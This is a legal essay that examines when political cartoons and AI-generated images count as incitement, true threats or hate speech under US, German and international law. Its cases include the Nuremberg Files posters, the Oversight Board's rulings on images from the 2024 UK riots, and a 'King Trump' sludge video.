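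### True threats

A statement can be a threat even if no crime is imminent and no audience is ready to act. The Supreme Court has explained that threats fall outside the First Amendment to protect people from the fear of violence, the disruption that fear causes, and the chance that the violence will happen.

In *Watts v. United States* (1969), the Supreme Court reviewed an 18-year-old's federal conviction for threatening President Lyndon Johnson. At a rally by the Washington Monument, he had told a discussion group that he had received his draft papers and would not go, and that if the army ever forced a weapon on him, the first person he would aim at was Johnson. His listeners laughed. The Court called the remark crude political hyperbole, citing its context, its conditional wording and the laughter. It did not give a general definition of a threat.

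The Supreme Court defined true threats in *Virginia v. Black* (2003), a case about a visual symbol, the burning cross. Virginia had banned burning a cross with intent to intimidate. Barry Black had burned one at a Klan rally on a farm, with the owner's permission, and two other men had tried to burn one in a Black neighbour's yard. The Court defined a true threat as a statement meant to convey, in earnest, that the speaker will use unlawful violence against "a particular individual or group of individuals", even if the speaker has no plan to do so. Virginia could therefore ban cross burning meant to intimidate. But the justices rejected a provision that let juries infer this intent from the burning alone, because a burning cross may threaten death on a neighbour's lawn but also serve as a ritual of solidarity among Klan members at a rally.

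Counterman v. Colorado settled what a state must prove about a speaker's state of mind to punish a threat. Between 2014 and 2016, Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a Colorado singer he had never met. She repeatedly blocked him, but he kept opening new accounts. Some messages were banal, some suggested that he was watching her, and a few were angry: "Staying in cyber life is going to kill you." She stopped walking alone and cancelled performances. To convict him, Colorado had to show only that a reasonable person would find the messages threatening. Counterman argued that the state also had to show that he understood they came across that way.

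Seven of the nine justices agreed with him that some awareness is necessary. Five of those seven, in an opinion by Justice Kagan, held that recklessness is enough, meaning that the speaker consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take the words as threatening violence. Kagan distinguished recklessness from purpose (the speaker wants them to feel threatened), knowledge (he is practically certain that they will) and negligence (he ought to see the risk but does not). Whether a statement is a threat still depends on what it conveys to the recipient. The Court also required a mental state because a person who fears prosecution for a misunderstanding may keep quiet about things he has a right to say.

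Justice Sotomayor agreed that Counterman's conviction could rest on recklessness, since he had stalked someone, but she wanted proof of intent for a single remark with no stalking. She warned that jurors' backgrounds affect when they think angry hyperbole becomes a threat, so the burden would fall hardest on fringe speakers and minorities. In a passage Reason quoted, she called prosecuting "heated words" for recklessness dangerous "in a climate of intense polarization". Her objection matters for political images because, under the majority's rule, someone who posts a violent cartoon of marchers as a joke, while aware that some of them may take it seriously, has the guilty mind that a threat requires. The defence then depends entirely on whether the cartoon conveys a serious intention to hurt anyone.

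### The "wanted" posters

The Ninth Circuit's ruling is the fullest treatment of how an image can become a threat because of what happened to other people. On 10 March 1993 Michael Griffin shot and killed David Gunn, a doctor, at an abortion clinic in Pensacola, Florida. Opponents of abortion had earlier circulated "WANTED" and "unWANTED" posters with Gunn's name, photograph and address. In August a gunman killed George Patterson, the subject of another poster, who ran the clinic where Gunn had worked. In July 1994 Paul Hill murdered a third doctor, John Britton, after helping to prepare a poster about him. None of the posters called for violence, and the "WANTED" poster about Gunn invited people to pray, fast and write to him.

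Many anti-abortion activists condemned the killings, but some who would not formed the American Coalition of Life Activists (ACLA). In January 1995 it released a poster headed "GUILTY" that named 13 doctors as "The Deadly Dozen", printed some of their home addresses and offered $5,000 for information leading to their arrest, conviction and loss of licence. The next day the FBI offered the doctors protection and advised them to wear bulletproof vests. Knowing this, an allied magazine reprinted the poster in an issue with the grim reaper on its cover. In August ACLA released a poster about one doctor, Robert Crist. ACLA also supplied material for the Nuremberg Files, a website that listed about 200 people as abortionists. The site printed the names of working doctors in black, greyed out the names of the wounded and struck through the names of the dead.

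Four doctors and two clinics sued under a federal law against threats of force towards people who provide abortions. A jury found for them and awarded $108.5 million in punitive damages. Three appeal judges threw the verdict out in 2001. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Appeals court deems anti-abortion site threat*, a larger bench of the same court restored the verdict a year later by six votes to five, but told the trial judge to reconsider the punitive damages.

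Judge Rymer, for the majority, accepted that nothing printed on the posters was a threat, but found a threat in their format. Three doctors had been murdered after appearing on posters of this type, so by 1995 the "wanted" poster had "acquired currency as a death threat" among doctors who performed abortions. Changing the heading from "WANTED" to "GUILTY" made no difference. Rymer compared the posters to two Ryder rental trucks that an activist had parked in the driveways of an abortion clinic. A Ryder truck had carried the bomb that destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City, and the activist knew the staff would remember it. An appeals court upheld his conviction. ACLA's members also knew their posters frightened people, and one of its leaders testified, "if I was an abortionist, I would be afraid."

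The majority was more cautious about the website. It found that a list of hundreds of names, compiled in the hope of future trials, was offensive but lawful. The list became a threat only against the four doctors who had sued, because their names also appeared on the posters and were listed beside the struck-through names of murdered colleagues. The court's order was narrow too. It barred ACLA from publishing the posters with the specific intent to threaten these doctors and clinics, and it made the defendants hand over their copies because it considered the posters tools for frightening people.

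Judge Kozinski, dissenting, argued that a threat warns of harm that the speaker controls. "If you walk in that neighborhood late at night, you're going to get mugged" frightens the listener, but it is a threat only if the speaker or a friend will do the mugging. Hill was the only poster-maker who had killed anyone, and he was not a defendant. Nobody had shown that ACLA's members planned violence or worked with people who did. Elizabeth Newhall, one of the doctors who sued, said that her fear came from being visible to "all the John Salvis in the world". Salvi had killed two clinic workers and had no known link to the posters. On this view the posters were at most a call for strangers to act, so they should be judged as incitement, and nobody claimed that the violence was imminent. Kozinski added that Evers had been far more explicit, since he said that "we" would break people's necks. In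 a separate dissent, Judge Reinhardt objected that the majority gave public political speech no more protection than a private threat.

Rymer answered that fear is the harm the law addresses, and that a doctor's fear does not depend on who would do the shooting. She also distinguished the case of Evers, who had spoken off the cuff, named no specific people in his threat and belonged to no organisation with a record of carrying out such threats.

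The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, and its later definitions of true threats partly support each side. In Counterman, the Court described true threats as conveying that "a speaker means to" commit violence, which is close to Kozinski's position. But Black concerned burning crosses, which convey a threat without stating it, as Rymer had said the posters did. The outcome would probably be the same under Counterman's recklessness rule, because the statute already required an intent to intimidate and the trial judge had found that each defendant specifically intended to threaten the doctors.

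The history behind an image does not always make it a threat. In an earlier Ninth Circuit case, a professor had published violent writings and cartoons in an underground campus newspaper, and the judges decided that its readers would take them as hyperbole. But under the poster ruling, the same image can be lawful one year and a threat the next. An operator who checks only the request and the finished picture, without following the news, cannot detect that change.

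### No general offence of hate speech

The laws on incitement and threats both concern violence. Many countries also punish expression that stirs up hatred against a racial or religious group, and the Supreme Court once let American states do something similar. An Illinois law made it a crime to exhibit any "lithograph, moving picture, play, drama or sketch" that portrayed depravity or lack of virtue in people of any race or religion and exposed them to contempt. Illinois convicted Joseph Beauharnais under this law for handing out leaflets that urged Chicago to stop Black people from moving into white neighbourhoods. In *Beauharnais v. Illinois* (1952) the Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four, treating the leaflets as libel of a group. The Court has never formally overruled that decision, but it has since narrowed libel law so far that lower courts seldom rely on *Beauharnais*.

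In *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance against symbols that arouse anger or alarm "on the basis of race, color, creed, religion or gender". The city had used it to prosecute one of several teenagers who burned a cross in a Black family's yard. Minnesota's highest court had read the ordinance to cover only fighting words, the face-to-face insults likely to start a brawl, which the First Amendment doesn't protect. Justice Scalia reasoned that a city that bans some fighting words still cannot choose them by topic. The ordinance left people free to use equally vicious insults about someone's political affiliation or union membership, so its list of protected traits made it unconstitutional. Companies can lawfully use the same kind of list because the First Amendment binds only government, but a "No Kings" marcher might object, as Scalia did, that such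 rules cover insults about some traits and not about politics.

In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), the Supreme Court held by eight votes to one that the Westboro Baptist Church was not liable for picketing near the funeral of Matthew Snyder, a marine killed in Iraq, with signs such as "Thank God for Dead Soldiers". A jury had awarded Snyder's father millions of dollars for emotional distress, but the Court ruled for the church because its members were speaking about public matters on public land and obeying the police. The fighting-words doctrine is the only remaining basis for punishing hateful insults as such, and it has almost no practical effect. Kagan noted in *Counterman* that the Court had not upheld a conviction under it in 80 years.

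The video of the Obamas as apes is lawful in the United States, and the Indian accounts' drawings of snakes in skullcaps would be too. To ban them, a government would have to argue that they threaten or incite violence, and on their face they do neither.

### The "King Trump" video under both tests

The clip in which a crowned Trump drops sludge on "No Kings" marchers does not meet any part of the incitement test. It doesn't ask viewers to do anything, and they could hardly copy what it shows. Trump posted it without comment on the evening after the rallies, so no crime was imminent or likely. If the clip coarsened its audience, that was a slow effect, which the test does not cover.

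The clip isn't a true threat either. The marchers had no reason to believe that the president meant to bomb them with excrement, and his staff's laughing emojis suggested ridicule. Sludge also conveys contempt more than bodily harm. Only the poster's identity supports treating the clip as a threat. In his dissent, Kozinski asks whether the speaker controls the harm, and a president commands real jets, unlike Xerias, the pseudonymous creator of the clip.

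That difference starts to matter if the clip shows gunfire instead of sludge and the deaths look real. The clip would still not be incitement, because it calls on nobody to act. Whether it is a threat depends on who posts it. If Xerias posted it, it would be a bloodthirsty fantasy, much like the professor's cartoons. If the president posted it, people who intended to march again might reasonably read it as a warning. Courts would probably still call it hyperbole if nothing in the post pointed to a future march, but that outcome is less certain than it is for the sludge clip. Realism alone decides little, because a lifelike film of a massacre that never happened may deceive people without threatening them.

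If the clip kept its sludge and named next Saturday's march in Chicago, it would still be only an insult. If the gunfire were restored as well, the clip would show violence against an identifiable group of people at a known place and time. That comes close to the definition of a true threat in Black, and a poster who saw that the marchers might take it seriously would be reckless. Incitement would be harder to establish, because a post a week ahead gives people time to calm down, and Hess suggests that the justices would consider that too remote. The answer would change if the march were already under way and the caption told followers nearby to go and shoot. A caption that sent a crowd round the corner to throw buckets of filth at the marchers could also count as incitement to lawless action, because throwing filth at people is a battery.

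A recent attack is the hardest change to handle, because it can alter the legal result even though the picture stays the same. After one shooting at a march, the original clip would be tasteless but still lawful. But if sludge clips about three marches had circulated, and a gunman had fired on each march soon afterwards, anyone who knew this and posted a clip about the next march would be roughly where ACLA was in 1995. On Rymer's reasoning, the cartoon could be a death threat, however silly it looked. Kozinski would ask for evidence linking the poster to the gunmen. The size of the crowd would also weaken the case, since Rymer was more lenient toward a list of hundreds than toward posters naming a few doctors. Harry Sisson, whose face is recognisable in the clip, would have a stronger claim than the marchers around him.

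### Whom the law reaches

Someone who only requests an image and keeps the file has not threatened or incited anyone, since both offences require communication. Legal exposure starts when the image reaches other people. Each person's own state of mind then counts, because the creator may be joking while someone who forwards the image is not, or the reverse. Incitement requires the poster to intend imminent crime. Under Counterman v. Colorado, a true threat requires at least conscious disregard of the risk that others will feel threatened.

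The person posting must also know what the post contains. Kagan's example is a messenger who delivers a sealed envelope without knowing it contains a threatening letter. Somebody who forwards a long video without watching its last seconds could make the same defense, but the ACLA members who republished the Deadly Dozen poster knew what it was.

The company that makes the generator is harder to hold liable. When it sends a picture to the customer who requested it, it communicates with that customer, who is rarely the target. Its filters may have checked the request, but normally no employee saw it, so it would be nearly impossible to prove that the company intended a crime. Recklessness is easier to imagine, for example if police had warned the company that attackers were using its images to frighten members of a particular mosque and it had done nothing. Even then, a prosecutor would have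 to persuade a court that the company, and not its customer, made the threat. Claims that a company assisted its customer face a further obstacle in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Supreme Court rejected a suit that blamed social media companies for an Islamic State attack. The Court found that hosting the group's material along with everyone else's was not knowing and substantial help with that attack.

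Section 230, a 1996 statute, may limit civil suits. Under it, no provider or user of an interactive computer service shall be treated as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". This shields platforms from most suits over what their users post. Because the statute also covers users, the California Supreme Court has applied it to a woman who reposted someone else's article. Section 230 does not affect federal criminal law.

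It is unsettled whether Section 230 shields a generator. The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A company can argue that the user supplied the idea and its software only carried it out. The opposing argument is that the user typed a sentence and the software produced every pixel. At a 2023 hearing, Justice Gorsuch suggested that an AI program that generates content goes beyond what the statute protects. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, have also said it was not meant to cover generative AI. The question is harder when the user uploads a picture. The maker of the "King Trump" clip used Sisson's own footage, so part of the result came from outside the software, although the jet and the sludge presumably did not.

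American law also seems to protect a company's right to refuse to make such images. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large platforms moderate posts. The justices sent both cases back to the lower courts, but Kagan wrote for the majority that choosing and arranging other people's speech is itself expression, and that a state may not interfere merely to produce a better balance of views. By that logic, a state could not order a generator's maker to draw sludge on protesters in the name of neutrality. The maker's claim looks even stronger than a platform's, because the state would be making it create the picture. In *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, Mei (2026) predicts that courts will probably strike down content moderation mandates from either political side, and regrets this because the same reasoning defeats laws meant to protect children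 and elections.

In a separate opinion in Moody, Justice Barrett questioned whether any human being makes an expressive choice when a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove hateful content and the tool decides what is hateful. Most refusals by a generator are decisions of that kind. A company that writes a detailed rule about degrading images can at least point to the choices of the people who wrote it.

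Companies also take on legal risk when they claim the output as their own expression. About two months after Moody, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia ruled that TikTok's recommendations were TikTok's own speech, and that Section 230 therefore did not protect them. If a company claims a right to choose which images its generator produces, a victim's lawyer may use that claim to argue that Section 230 does not protect those images either.

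Courts have begun to ask whether AI output is speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, in Florida, refused to dismiss a suit against Character.AI by the mother of a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after long conversations with its chatbot. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. Conway was not prepared to hold at that stage that they were speech, though she let the company invoke its users' right to receive them. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the question. Three months after Conway's ruling, in a case that began with a parody, a federal judge in California treated AI-made election videos as ordinary protected speech and struck down a state law against deceptive ones.

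The two rulings are compatible, because the California case concerned people who had made videos to express their own opinions. Mei argues that current doctrine protects AI-generated content in general, and finds no established exception that clearly fits either AI pornography or political misinformation. An image generator falls between the two cases. A person chose the subject of the "King Trump" clip and probably the joke, so a court would almost certainly treat posting it as speech. But nobody may have chosen the faces of the synthetic marchers, and neither judge had to decide whether the company has a free-speech right in that part of the picture.

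## International law and the Facebook rulings on riot images

American law permits almost all hateful expression unless it threatens someone or is about to set off a crime. Most other democracies also punish some incitement to hatred, and a UN treaty obliges them to prohibit it. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has committed to respecting human rights, and the body that reviews its moderation decisions judges them against the same treaty. Two of those decisions concerned pictures, probably AI-generated, from the 2024 riots in Britain.

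### Article 20 and the six factors

Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty the UN General Assembly adopted in 1966, protects expression of every kind. A state may restrict expression only through a clear law, and only where necessary for a purpose such as public order or the rights of others. Article 20(2) requires states to have a law against "advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred" that amounts to "incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence". David Kaye, the UN's Special Rapporteur on free expression, pointed out in *Promotion and protection of the right to freedom of opinion and expression* (2019) that this law need not be a criminal one. The United States ratified the Covenant in 1992 with a reservation, so Article 20 does not oblige it to restrict speech that its constitution protects.

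Article 20(2) does not mention political opinion, so it does not require states to protect the marchers in the "King Trump" video. Kaye finds this too narrow and argues that the ban on incitement should now cover every ground in the Covenant's general guarantee against discrimination, including political opinion, sex, disability and migrant status. This is an expert's recommendation, and the treaty's wording has not changed. States can still protect marchers under Article 19, through ordinary laws against threats or disorder.

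Words like "hostility" are vague, and governments have taken advantage of that. In 2011 the UN's human rights office (OHCHR) held workshops in Vienna, Nairobi, Bangkok and Santiago on how countries were using their incitement laws. In October 2012 experts meeting in Morocco adopted the Rabat Plan of Action, an appendix to OHCHR's *Informe de la Alta Comisionada de las Naciones Unidas* (2013). The experts complained that real incitement often went unpunished, while some governments used vague incitement laws to persecute the minorities those laws exist to protect.

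They wanted a high bar for criminal cases and proposed six factors for judging a statement:

- Context is the social and political situation at the time.
- Speaker refers to a person's standing with the audience.
- Intent has to be real. Recklessness is not enough, and merely circulating material is not advocacy.
- Content and form include how direct and provocative the statement was, and its style.
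- Extent takes in the size of the audience, how often the message went out, and whether the audience had the means to act on it.
- Likelihood includes imminence. Nobody has to commit the crime, but a court must find a reasonable probability that the statement would have produced action against the group, by a fairly direct route.

A statement must meet all six parts of the Rabat test to be a crime, according to OHCHR's *One-pager on "incitement to hatred"* (2022), though the Plan itself does not spell this out. The Rabat test covers more kinds of harm than the American test for incitement, since it counts discrimination and hostility as well as violence. But the hatred must be severe. The Plan uses a definition from the free-speech group ARTICLE 19, which describes hatred as "intense and irrational emotions of opprobrium, enmity and detestation".

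The Plan protects religious believers rather than their beliefs. The experts called on states to repeal their blasphemy laws and said that freedom of religion includes no right to a religion free from ridicule. A court that followed them would allow a cartoon mocking a doctrine but would examine much more closely the snake in a skullcap that Indian accounts posted, because the snake represents Muslims themselves. The experts also identified expression that deserves no penalty of any kind but still raises concern about tolerance and civility, and most degrading cartoons probably fall into that category.

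### Two German offences

National laws can protect more groups than the Covenant requires. Section 130 of the German Criminal Code punishes *Volksverhetzung*, roughly "incitement of the people", with up to five years in prison. It protects national, racial, religious and ethnic groups and also "parts of the population". The offence covers stirring up hatred against such a group or calling for violence or arbitrary measures against it, as well as attacking people's human dignity by insulting, maliciously disparaging or defaming the group. In either case, the conduct must be liable to disturb the public peace.

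In *3 StR 602/14* (2015), Germany's Federal Court of Justice defined a "part of the population" as a sizeable group of people whose shared features set them apart from everyone else. Those features may be political, social or professional. German courts have accepted workers, civil servants, Bavarians, Freemasons and people on welfare as such groups. Marchers with a common cause and immigration agents could therefore qualify in principle.

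In practice, the "No Kings" marchers might not count as a protected group under section 130 of the German Criminal Code. In the 2015 case, which concerned a far-right internet radio station, one conviction failed because a song's insult to women who consort with foreigners did not identify a definable group. The court explained that a label is too vague if it covers a huge number of people with clearly different attitudes or political leanings. German case law has also rejected the label "left-wing and Antifa brood". A defence lawyer could make much the same argument about the nearly seven million marchers, who agreed about one president but perhaps little else. Harry Sisson, the influencer in the video, would face the same problem. Section 130 originally mentioned only segments of the population, and BUG's *Revising section 130 of the Criminal Code* describes how an EU decision required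 Germany to cover individual members too. However, an individual's protection still depends on belonging to a protected group.

German judges also have to establish what a statement means before they punish anyone for it. In *203 StRR 67/25* (2025), the BayObLG, Bavaria's highest criminal court, reviewed the case of a man whom lower courts had fined 6,000 euros for twice posting a text on Facebook about immigrants who "terrorised" whole districts and should go back "behind the Bosporus or to Africa". The BayObLG quashed the conviction and ordered a new hearing because the lower court had not settled whether the target was Muslims living in Germany, foreigners from Arab or Muslim countries, or German citizens with that background. The lower court had also ignored a milder reading, in which the text attacked only violent extremists. German courts must adopt the reading of an ambiguous statement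 that favours the accused unless they can rule it out with convincing reasons.

That rule favors pictures because a drawing of four men, unlike a sentence, can't specify whether it means all Muslims or only some. The rule matters less once a court has found an attack on human dignity, since BGH's *3 StR 27/18* (2018) then rules out weighing free speech against it. Such attacks generally deny people's right to live in the community as equals. The Obama ape video comes much closer to doing that than the sludge does.

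Section 131 of the code applies even if the material targets no group. In the 2003 wording that *StGB § 131 Gewaltdarstellung* reproduces, it covers material that shows cruel or inhuman violence "against humans or human-like beings" and glorifies it, plays it down, or presents the cruelty in a way that violates human dignity. Drawing the victim as a human-shaped monster therefore does not avoid the offence. The section also covers making such material in order to distribute it. The victims' politics do not matter, so a gloating clip of police torturing marchers is treated the same as one of a mob torturing immigration agents. However, the violence must be considerably cruel, so the AI clips of protesters being maced and agents being marched along a subway platform would very probably not qualify, and clips involving sewage certainly would not.

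### Incitement to genocide

International law directly punishes individuals for inciting others only in the most extreme case, genocide. UNHCR's *Special considerations for hate speech* notes that "direct and public incitement" to genocide is a crime under the Genocide Convention and the statute of the International Criminal Court. The leading convictions arose from the Rwandan genocide. In December 2003, a UN tribunal convicted Ferdinand Nahimana, a founder of the radio station RTLM, of this crime among others and sentenced him to life in prison.

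The appeals judges cut Nahimana's sentence to 30 years in 2007 and narrowed the grounds for his conviction. They held him responsible for incitement only in broadcasts after 6 April 1994, when the massacres began, because he had failed to stop staff under his authority. RTLM had also stirred up ethnic hatred earlier that year, but the judges found no proof that it had directly incited genocide then.

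The same trial considered a 1991 cover of the newspaper *Kangura*, published by its editor, Hassan Ngeze, which asked what weapons would defeat the "cockroaches" and showed a machete beside the question. The trial judges read the machete as the answer. The appeal judges set the cover aside because the tribunal had power only over crimes committed in 1994, but they upheld Ngeze's conviction for incitement based on issues from that year. The trial judges' approach of reading the picture and words together, with neither complete alone, reappeared in a dispute about Facebook.

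### The British riot pictures

Meta created the Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts, to review its moderation decisions. The Board's rulings on particular posts bind the company, but its policy recommendations do not. *Posts Supporting UK Riots*, which the Board decided on 23 April 2025, is the fullest treatment so far of AI images and incitement.

On 29 July 2024, a 17-year-old killed three girls and injured ten other people at a dance workshop in Southport, in north-west England. False rumours spread that the killer was a Muslim asylum seeker who had come by boat. One post repeating such claims received more than six million shares. Protests followed in 28 cities and towns, and many became riots. Crowds attacked mosques, refugee centres and hotels housing asylum seekers. The injured included more than 100 police officers.

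The Board took up three Facebook posts from that week. One was a text post urging people to smash mosques and set fire to buildings where "scum" lived. The other two had images that looked AI-generated. One, posted on 4 August, showed a giant, furious white man in a Union Jack T-shirt chasing several small Muslim men. Text over the image gave a time and place to gather in Newcastle on 10 August and the hashtag "EnoughIsEnough", and the caption read "Here we go again". The other, posted on 31 July, showed four bearded men in white tunics running after a crying blond toddler outside the Houses of Parliament. One man held a knife, and a plane was flying towards Big Ben. The caption included "Wake up".

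Users reported all three posts, but Meta's automated systems left them up, both initially and on appeal. No human at Meta reviewed any of them until the Oversight Board chose the cases. Meta then removed the text post but defended keeping the two images up. It saw the giant image as an invitation to a protest, with no threat or target, and said its rules protect political speech about protests even during widespread disorder. The Board's case announcement, *Posts Supporting UK Riots* (2024), describes Meta's policy around protests as favouring "maximum protection for voice". Meta read the toddler image as a reference to the specific man or men rumoured to be responsible for the Southport attack. Its rules forbade calling all Muslims murderers but allowed a statement about specific people.

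The Oversight Board ordered both pictures removed. It conceded that nothing written on the image of the giant called for violence. But by 4 August people had been attacking Muslims and migrants for days, and organisers had used the same hashtag to gather earlier crowds. In that context, "Here we go again" beside a white giant chasing men in Islamic dress, with a place and time, was a call to carry on. The Board said that Meta's claim to see no target "strains credulity".

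The Board found that the toddler image did not match the crime. It showed four men and a boy, but the Southport attacker was one person, by then known not to be a Muslim, and the victims were three girls. It also showed London and a plane that recalled 11 September 2001, neither of which had anything to do with the attack. The Board therefore treated the image as a general claim that Muslims are killers and terrorists who threaten British children. It added that even a picture of a lone Muslim should not have been allowed, because it would be strange to excuse hate speech on the basis of a false rumour fuelled by prejudice.

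The prosecution in Bavaria failed on a similar question, but the result here was the opposite. Meta looked for the narrowest plausible target and found one, much as a German court must when it tests for a harmless reading. The difference in method is justified because a wrong conviction gives someone a criminal record, while a wrong removal only takes down a post.

In this case, though, Meta's reading was not even plausible.

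British courts had been stricter than Meta. In August 2024 magistrates in Cumbria jailed Lee Joseph Dunn, 51, for eight weeks over pictures he had shared on Facebook. One showed men with knives outside Parliament and a crying white child in a Union flag T-shirt, so it must have been the toddler image or one very like it. His offence was sending grossly offensive messages, which does not require proof of incitement.

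For anyone writing image rules, the most important part of the decision is its criticism of Meta's checklists. The Board thought that moderators, and even Meta's policy staff, were looking for single elements that had to be present before they could find a violation. This guidance, written mainly for text, "ignores how visual imagery works". Meta's rule about criminality shows the problem. Until January 2025, its reviewers distinguished between saying that a group "are killers" and describing what some members had done. Since then, internal guidance has also allowed the statement that an entire group "kill", as a description of behaviour, while still forbidding the claim that they "are killers". The Board found this distinction confusing even in words. A picture cannot express it, because it can only show somebody doing something and leave viewers to decide whether that person represents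 the whole group.

The Board also applied the Rabat factors, less strictly than the UN's summary would require of a criminal court. It dealt with speaker, intent and extent in a single paragraph. Neither image post came from an influential user, one had fewer than 1,000 views, and none of the three users replied when the Board invited them to explain themselves. The Board reasoned that during severe disorder even an obscure post can go viral and cause great harm, and that the logo on the toddler image belonged to a prominent anti-immigrant account. That is a fair argument about risk but hardly evidence of intent. The Board also said that each post directly called for or encouraged violence. This is true of the giant image but doubtful for the toddler image, and Meta's own rule against calling a religious group criminals is a stronger ground for removing the latter. Companies may remove posts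 that a state may not punish. Kaye accepts that companies do not have governments' obligations, though he wants them to address the same questions about their users' freedom of expression.

The Board said directly that its decision did not depend on whether software had made the pictures, but it worried that AI tools were making persuasive visual hatred much easier to produce.

Meta agreed to remove both images within seven days. The Board had also asked for clear criteria for when a picture accuses a protected group of serious crime, but by June 2025 Meta was still "assessing feasibility", according to its *Posts Supporting UK Riots Bundle* (2024). Meta admitted that its guidance listed no visual signs of criminality, and said an exhaustive list would be difficult to write without catching people who share such pictures for legitimate reasons. It also did not designate the United Kingdom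 a high-risk location until 6 August, two days after the giant image was posted. Meta said it was reviewing the rules for starting its crisis measures.

### Two earlier cartoons

The Board had dealt with the same literal reading in a 2022 case about a cartoon from Croatia. A Facebook page had posted an edited version of Disney's *The Pied Piper* in which rats overrun the city of Knin. A piper drives them out with a nationalist song, and they leave with a tractor. Knin was the capital of the breakaway Serb state in Croatia until the Croatian army retook it in 1995, and many Serbs fled by tractor. People from the region would have understood that the rats represented Serbs, although the video never used the word "Serb".

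About 40 Croatian-speaking moderators decided that the video broke no rule. Meta at first upheld their decision, then conceded that the video violated the spirit of its policy, and accepted that it broke the policy as written only after the Board had taken the case. The Board found that comparing an ethnic group to rats was dehumanizing hate speech whether or not the video named the group, and that celebrating the expulsion of Serbs could intimidate those still living there. Its reasoning applies to cartoons generally, because animal caricature has always worked by allegory. A rule that covers only images naming their target will miss the animal images most likely to fit the psychologists' definition of dehumanization.

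In a second 2022 ruling, the Board reached the opposite result and ordered Meta to restore a cartoon posted by a Colombian user. The cartoon altered the national police emblem to show three officers beating a person on the ground, with a motto that translates as "baton and kick". Meta's systems had removed it 16 months after it was posted because somebody had wrongly added it to a bank of forbidden images. The cartoon showed more violence than the Croatian post with the rats, and it also showed blood, but it accused the police of brutality during protests against them and portrayed the person on the ground with sympathy. A rule based only on blows and blood would have removed the cartoon and allowed the Croatian post.

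### The "King Trump" video under the six factors

The "King Trump" clip falls outside the wording of Article 20(2) because the marchers are not a national, racial or religious group. The factors are still informative if one assumes, as Kaye does, that political opinion also counts.

The Rabat Plan's speaker factor, which concerns a person's standing with the audience, separates this clip from nearly every other degrading AI video. A president's followers include people who carry guns on his orders. Trump had sent National Guard troops and Marines to Los Angeles in June 2025, during protests against immigration raids, so the idea of him using the armed forces against demonstrators was not pure fantasy, although the clip's payload was. Under the factor for extent, the Plan also considers whether an audience has the means to act, and soldiers and federal agents plainly have them.

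His control of force also makes the incitement model fit badly. The Plan describes a triangle in which a speaker stirs up an audience, which then acts against a target. A president can harm marchers by issuing an order, without stirring up an audience. The marchers have reason to fear something closer to a threat, or to a signal that officials who treat them roughly will not get into trouble. The Plan covers some of that, because it counts discrimination as a harm and a government is well placed to discriminate, for example by refusing someone a permit or investigating them because they marched.

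The other factors mostly favour Trump. The context was tense, but no one was attacking "No Kings" marchers as crowds had attacked a mosque and migrants' hotels during the British riots. Although the clip's audience was vast, it expressed contempt in a comic form and urged nobody to do anything. Evidence of intent is thin, since Trump had not made the clip, he added no comment, and his staff laughed. The Plan does not treat mere circulation as advocacy. German law is similar, as the BGH attributes another person's message to someone who spreads it only if he recognisably makes it his own. That defence would not help Trump much, because he is the hero of the clip. Likelihood of harm is the weakest part of the case against him, because no evidence connects the clip to any act against a marcher.

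So the clip would not be a crime under the Rabat test, even with political opinion added to the list. It is expression that deserves criticism but no penalty. The Plan still applies to its poster, since OHCHR records the experts' view that political leaders should refrain from messages of intolerance and speak out promptly against them. Every factor would give the same result for a Democratic president who posted the same film about a conservative rally. Jared Moskowitz's reply, which dropped excrement on Speaker Johnson, is less serious under the test because a congressman commands no troops and his target was one powerful man.

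The result would change if Trump's clip shared the details that counted against the giant image. If the clip had named the next march during a week when mobs were beating marchers, context, content and likelihood would all have counted against him, and his office would have made each factor weigh more heavily. Xerias, who made the clip, would have been less able than Trump to do harm with it.

### What European law asks of generator makers

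European governments have written three large laws that touch generators, and none of them orders a company to refuse a degrading picture of marchers.

The EU's AI Act addresses generator makers most directly, mainly by requiring disclosure. From 2 August 2026, Article 50 requires providers of image and video generators to mark their output as artificial in a form that software can read. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a longer transition for generators already on the market. Professional users who publish deepfakes must also disclose that they are artificial, with a lighter duty for evidently satirical or fictional work. The Act defines a deepfake as something that would falsely appear authentic, so this duty would not cover a depiction of a crowned president in a sewage bomber, though the depiction would still need the machine-readable mark. The Act also bans a short list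 of uses, which does not include insulting a group.

Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models have to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The code of practice that the Commission endorsed in 2025 lists four that signatories must always consider: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The code does not single out hateful images, though a maker could choose to examine them as a danger to fundamental rights.

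The Digital Services Act regulates companies that carry or host what users provide. It relies on EU and national law to define illegal content, so a post that breaks section 130 is illegal content in Germany. Hosts must let people report such content, and they risk liability if they know of it and leave it up. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also study and reduce wider risks, including the spread of illegal content and harm to civic debate, or face fines of up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. It is debatable whether a stand-alone generator hosts anything, for much the same reason that Section 230's coverage of generators is uncertain in America. A generator built into a large social network is easier to regulate under the Act. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings against X, based on its duties as a platform, over its chatbot Grok, which had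 been producing sexualised pictures of real people.

Britain's Online Safety Act similarly places its main duties on services where users can encounter one another's content, and on search engines. These services must assess and reduce the risk of illegal content and take down what they find. Ofcom, the regulator, can fine them up to 10% of worldwide revenue. In November 2024 Ofcom told companies that the Act covers AI tools that let users share what they generate. A tool that shows a picture only to the person who requested it may fall outside those duties. Ministers announced in February 2026 that they would bring all AI chatbots under the rules on illegal content.

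Even for a service covered by the Act, the duty extends only as far as the criminal law. English law punishes stirring up hatred on grounds of race, religion and sexual orientation. For religion, the material must be threatening and the person must intend to stir up hatred, and the statute expressly protects ridicule and insult. English law has no equivalent offence of stirring up hatred of people for their political opinions. A British service that carried the "King Trump" clip, or a clip showing sewage dumped on an anti-immigration march, would have had no obvious duty to remove it.

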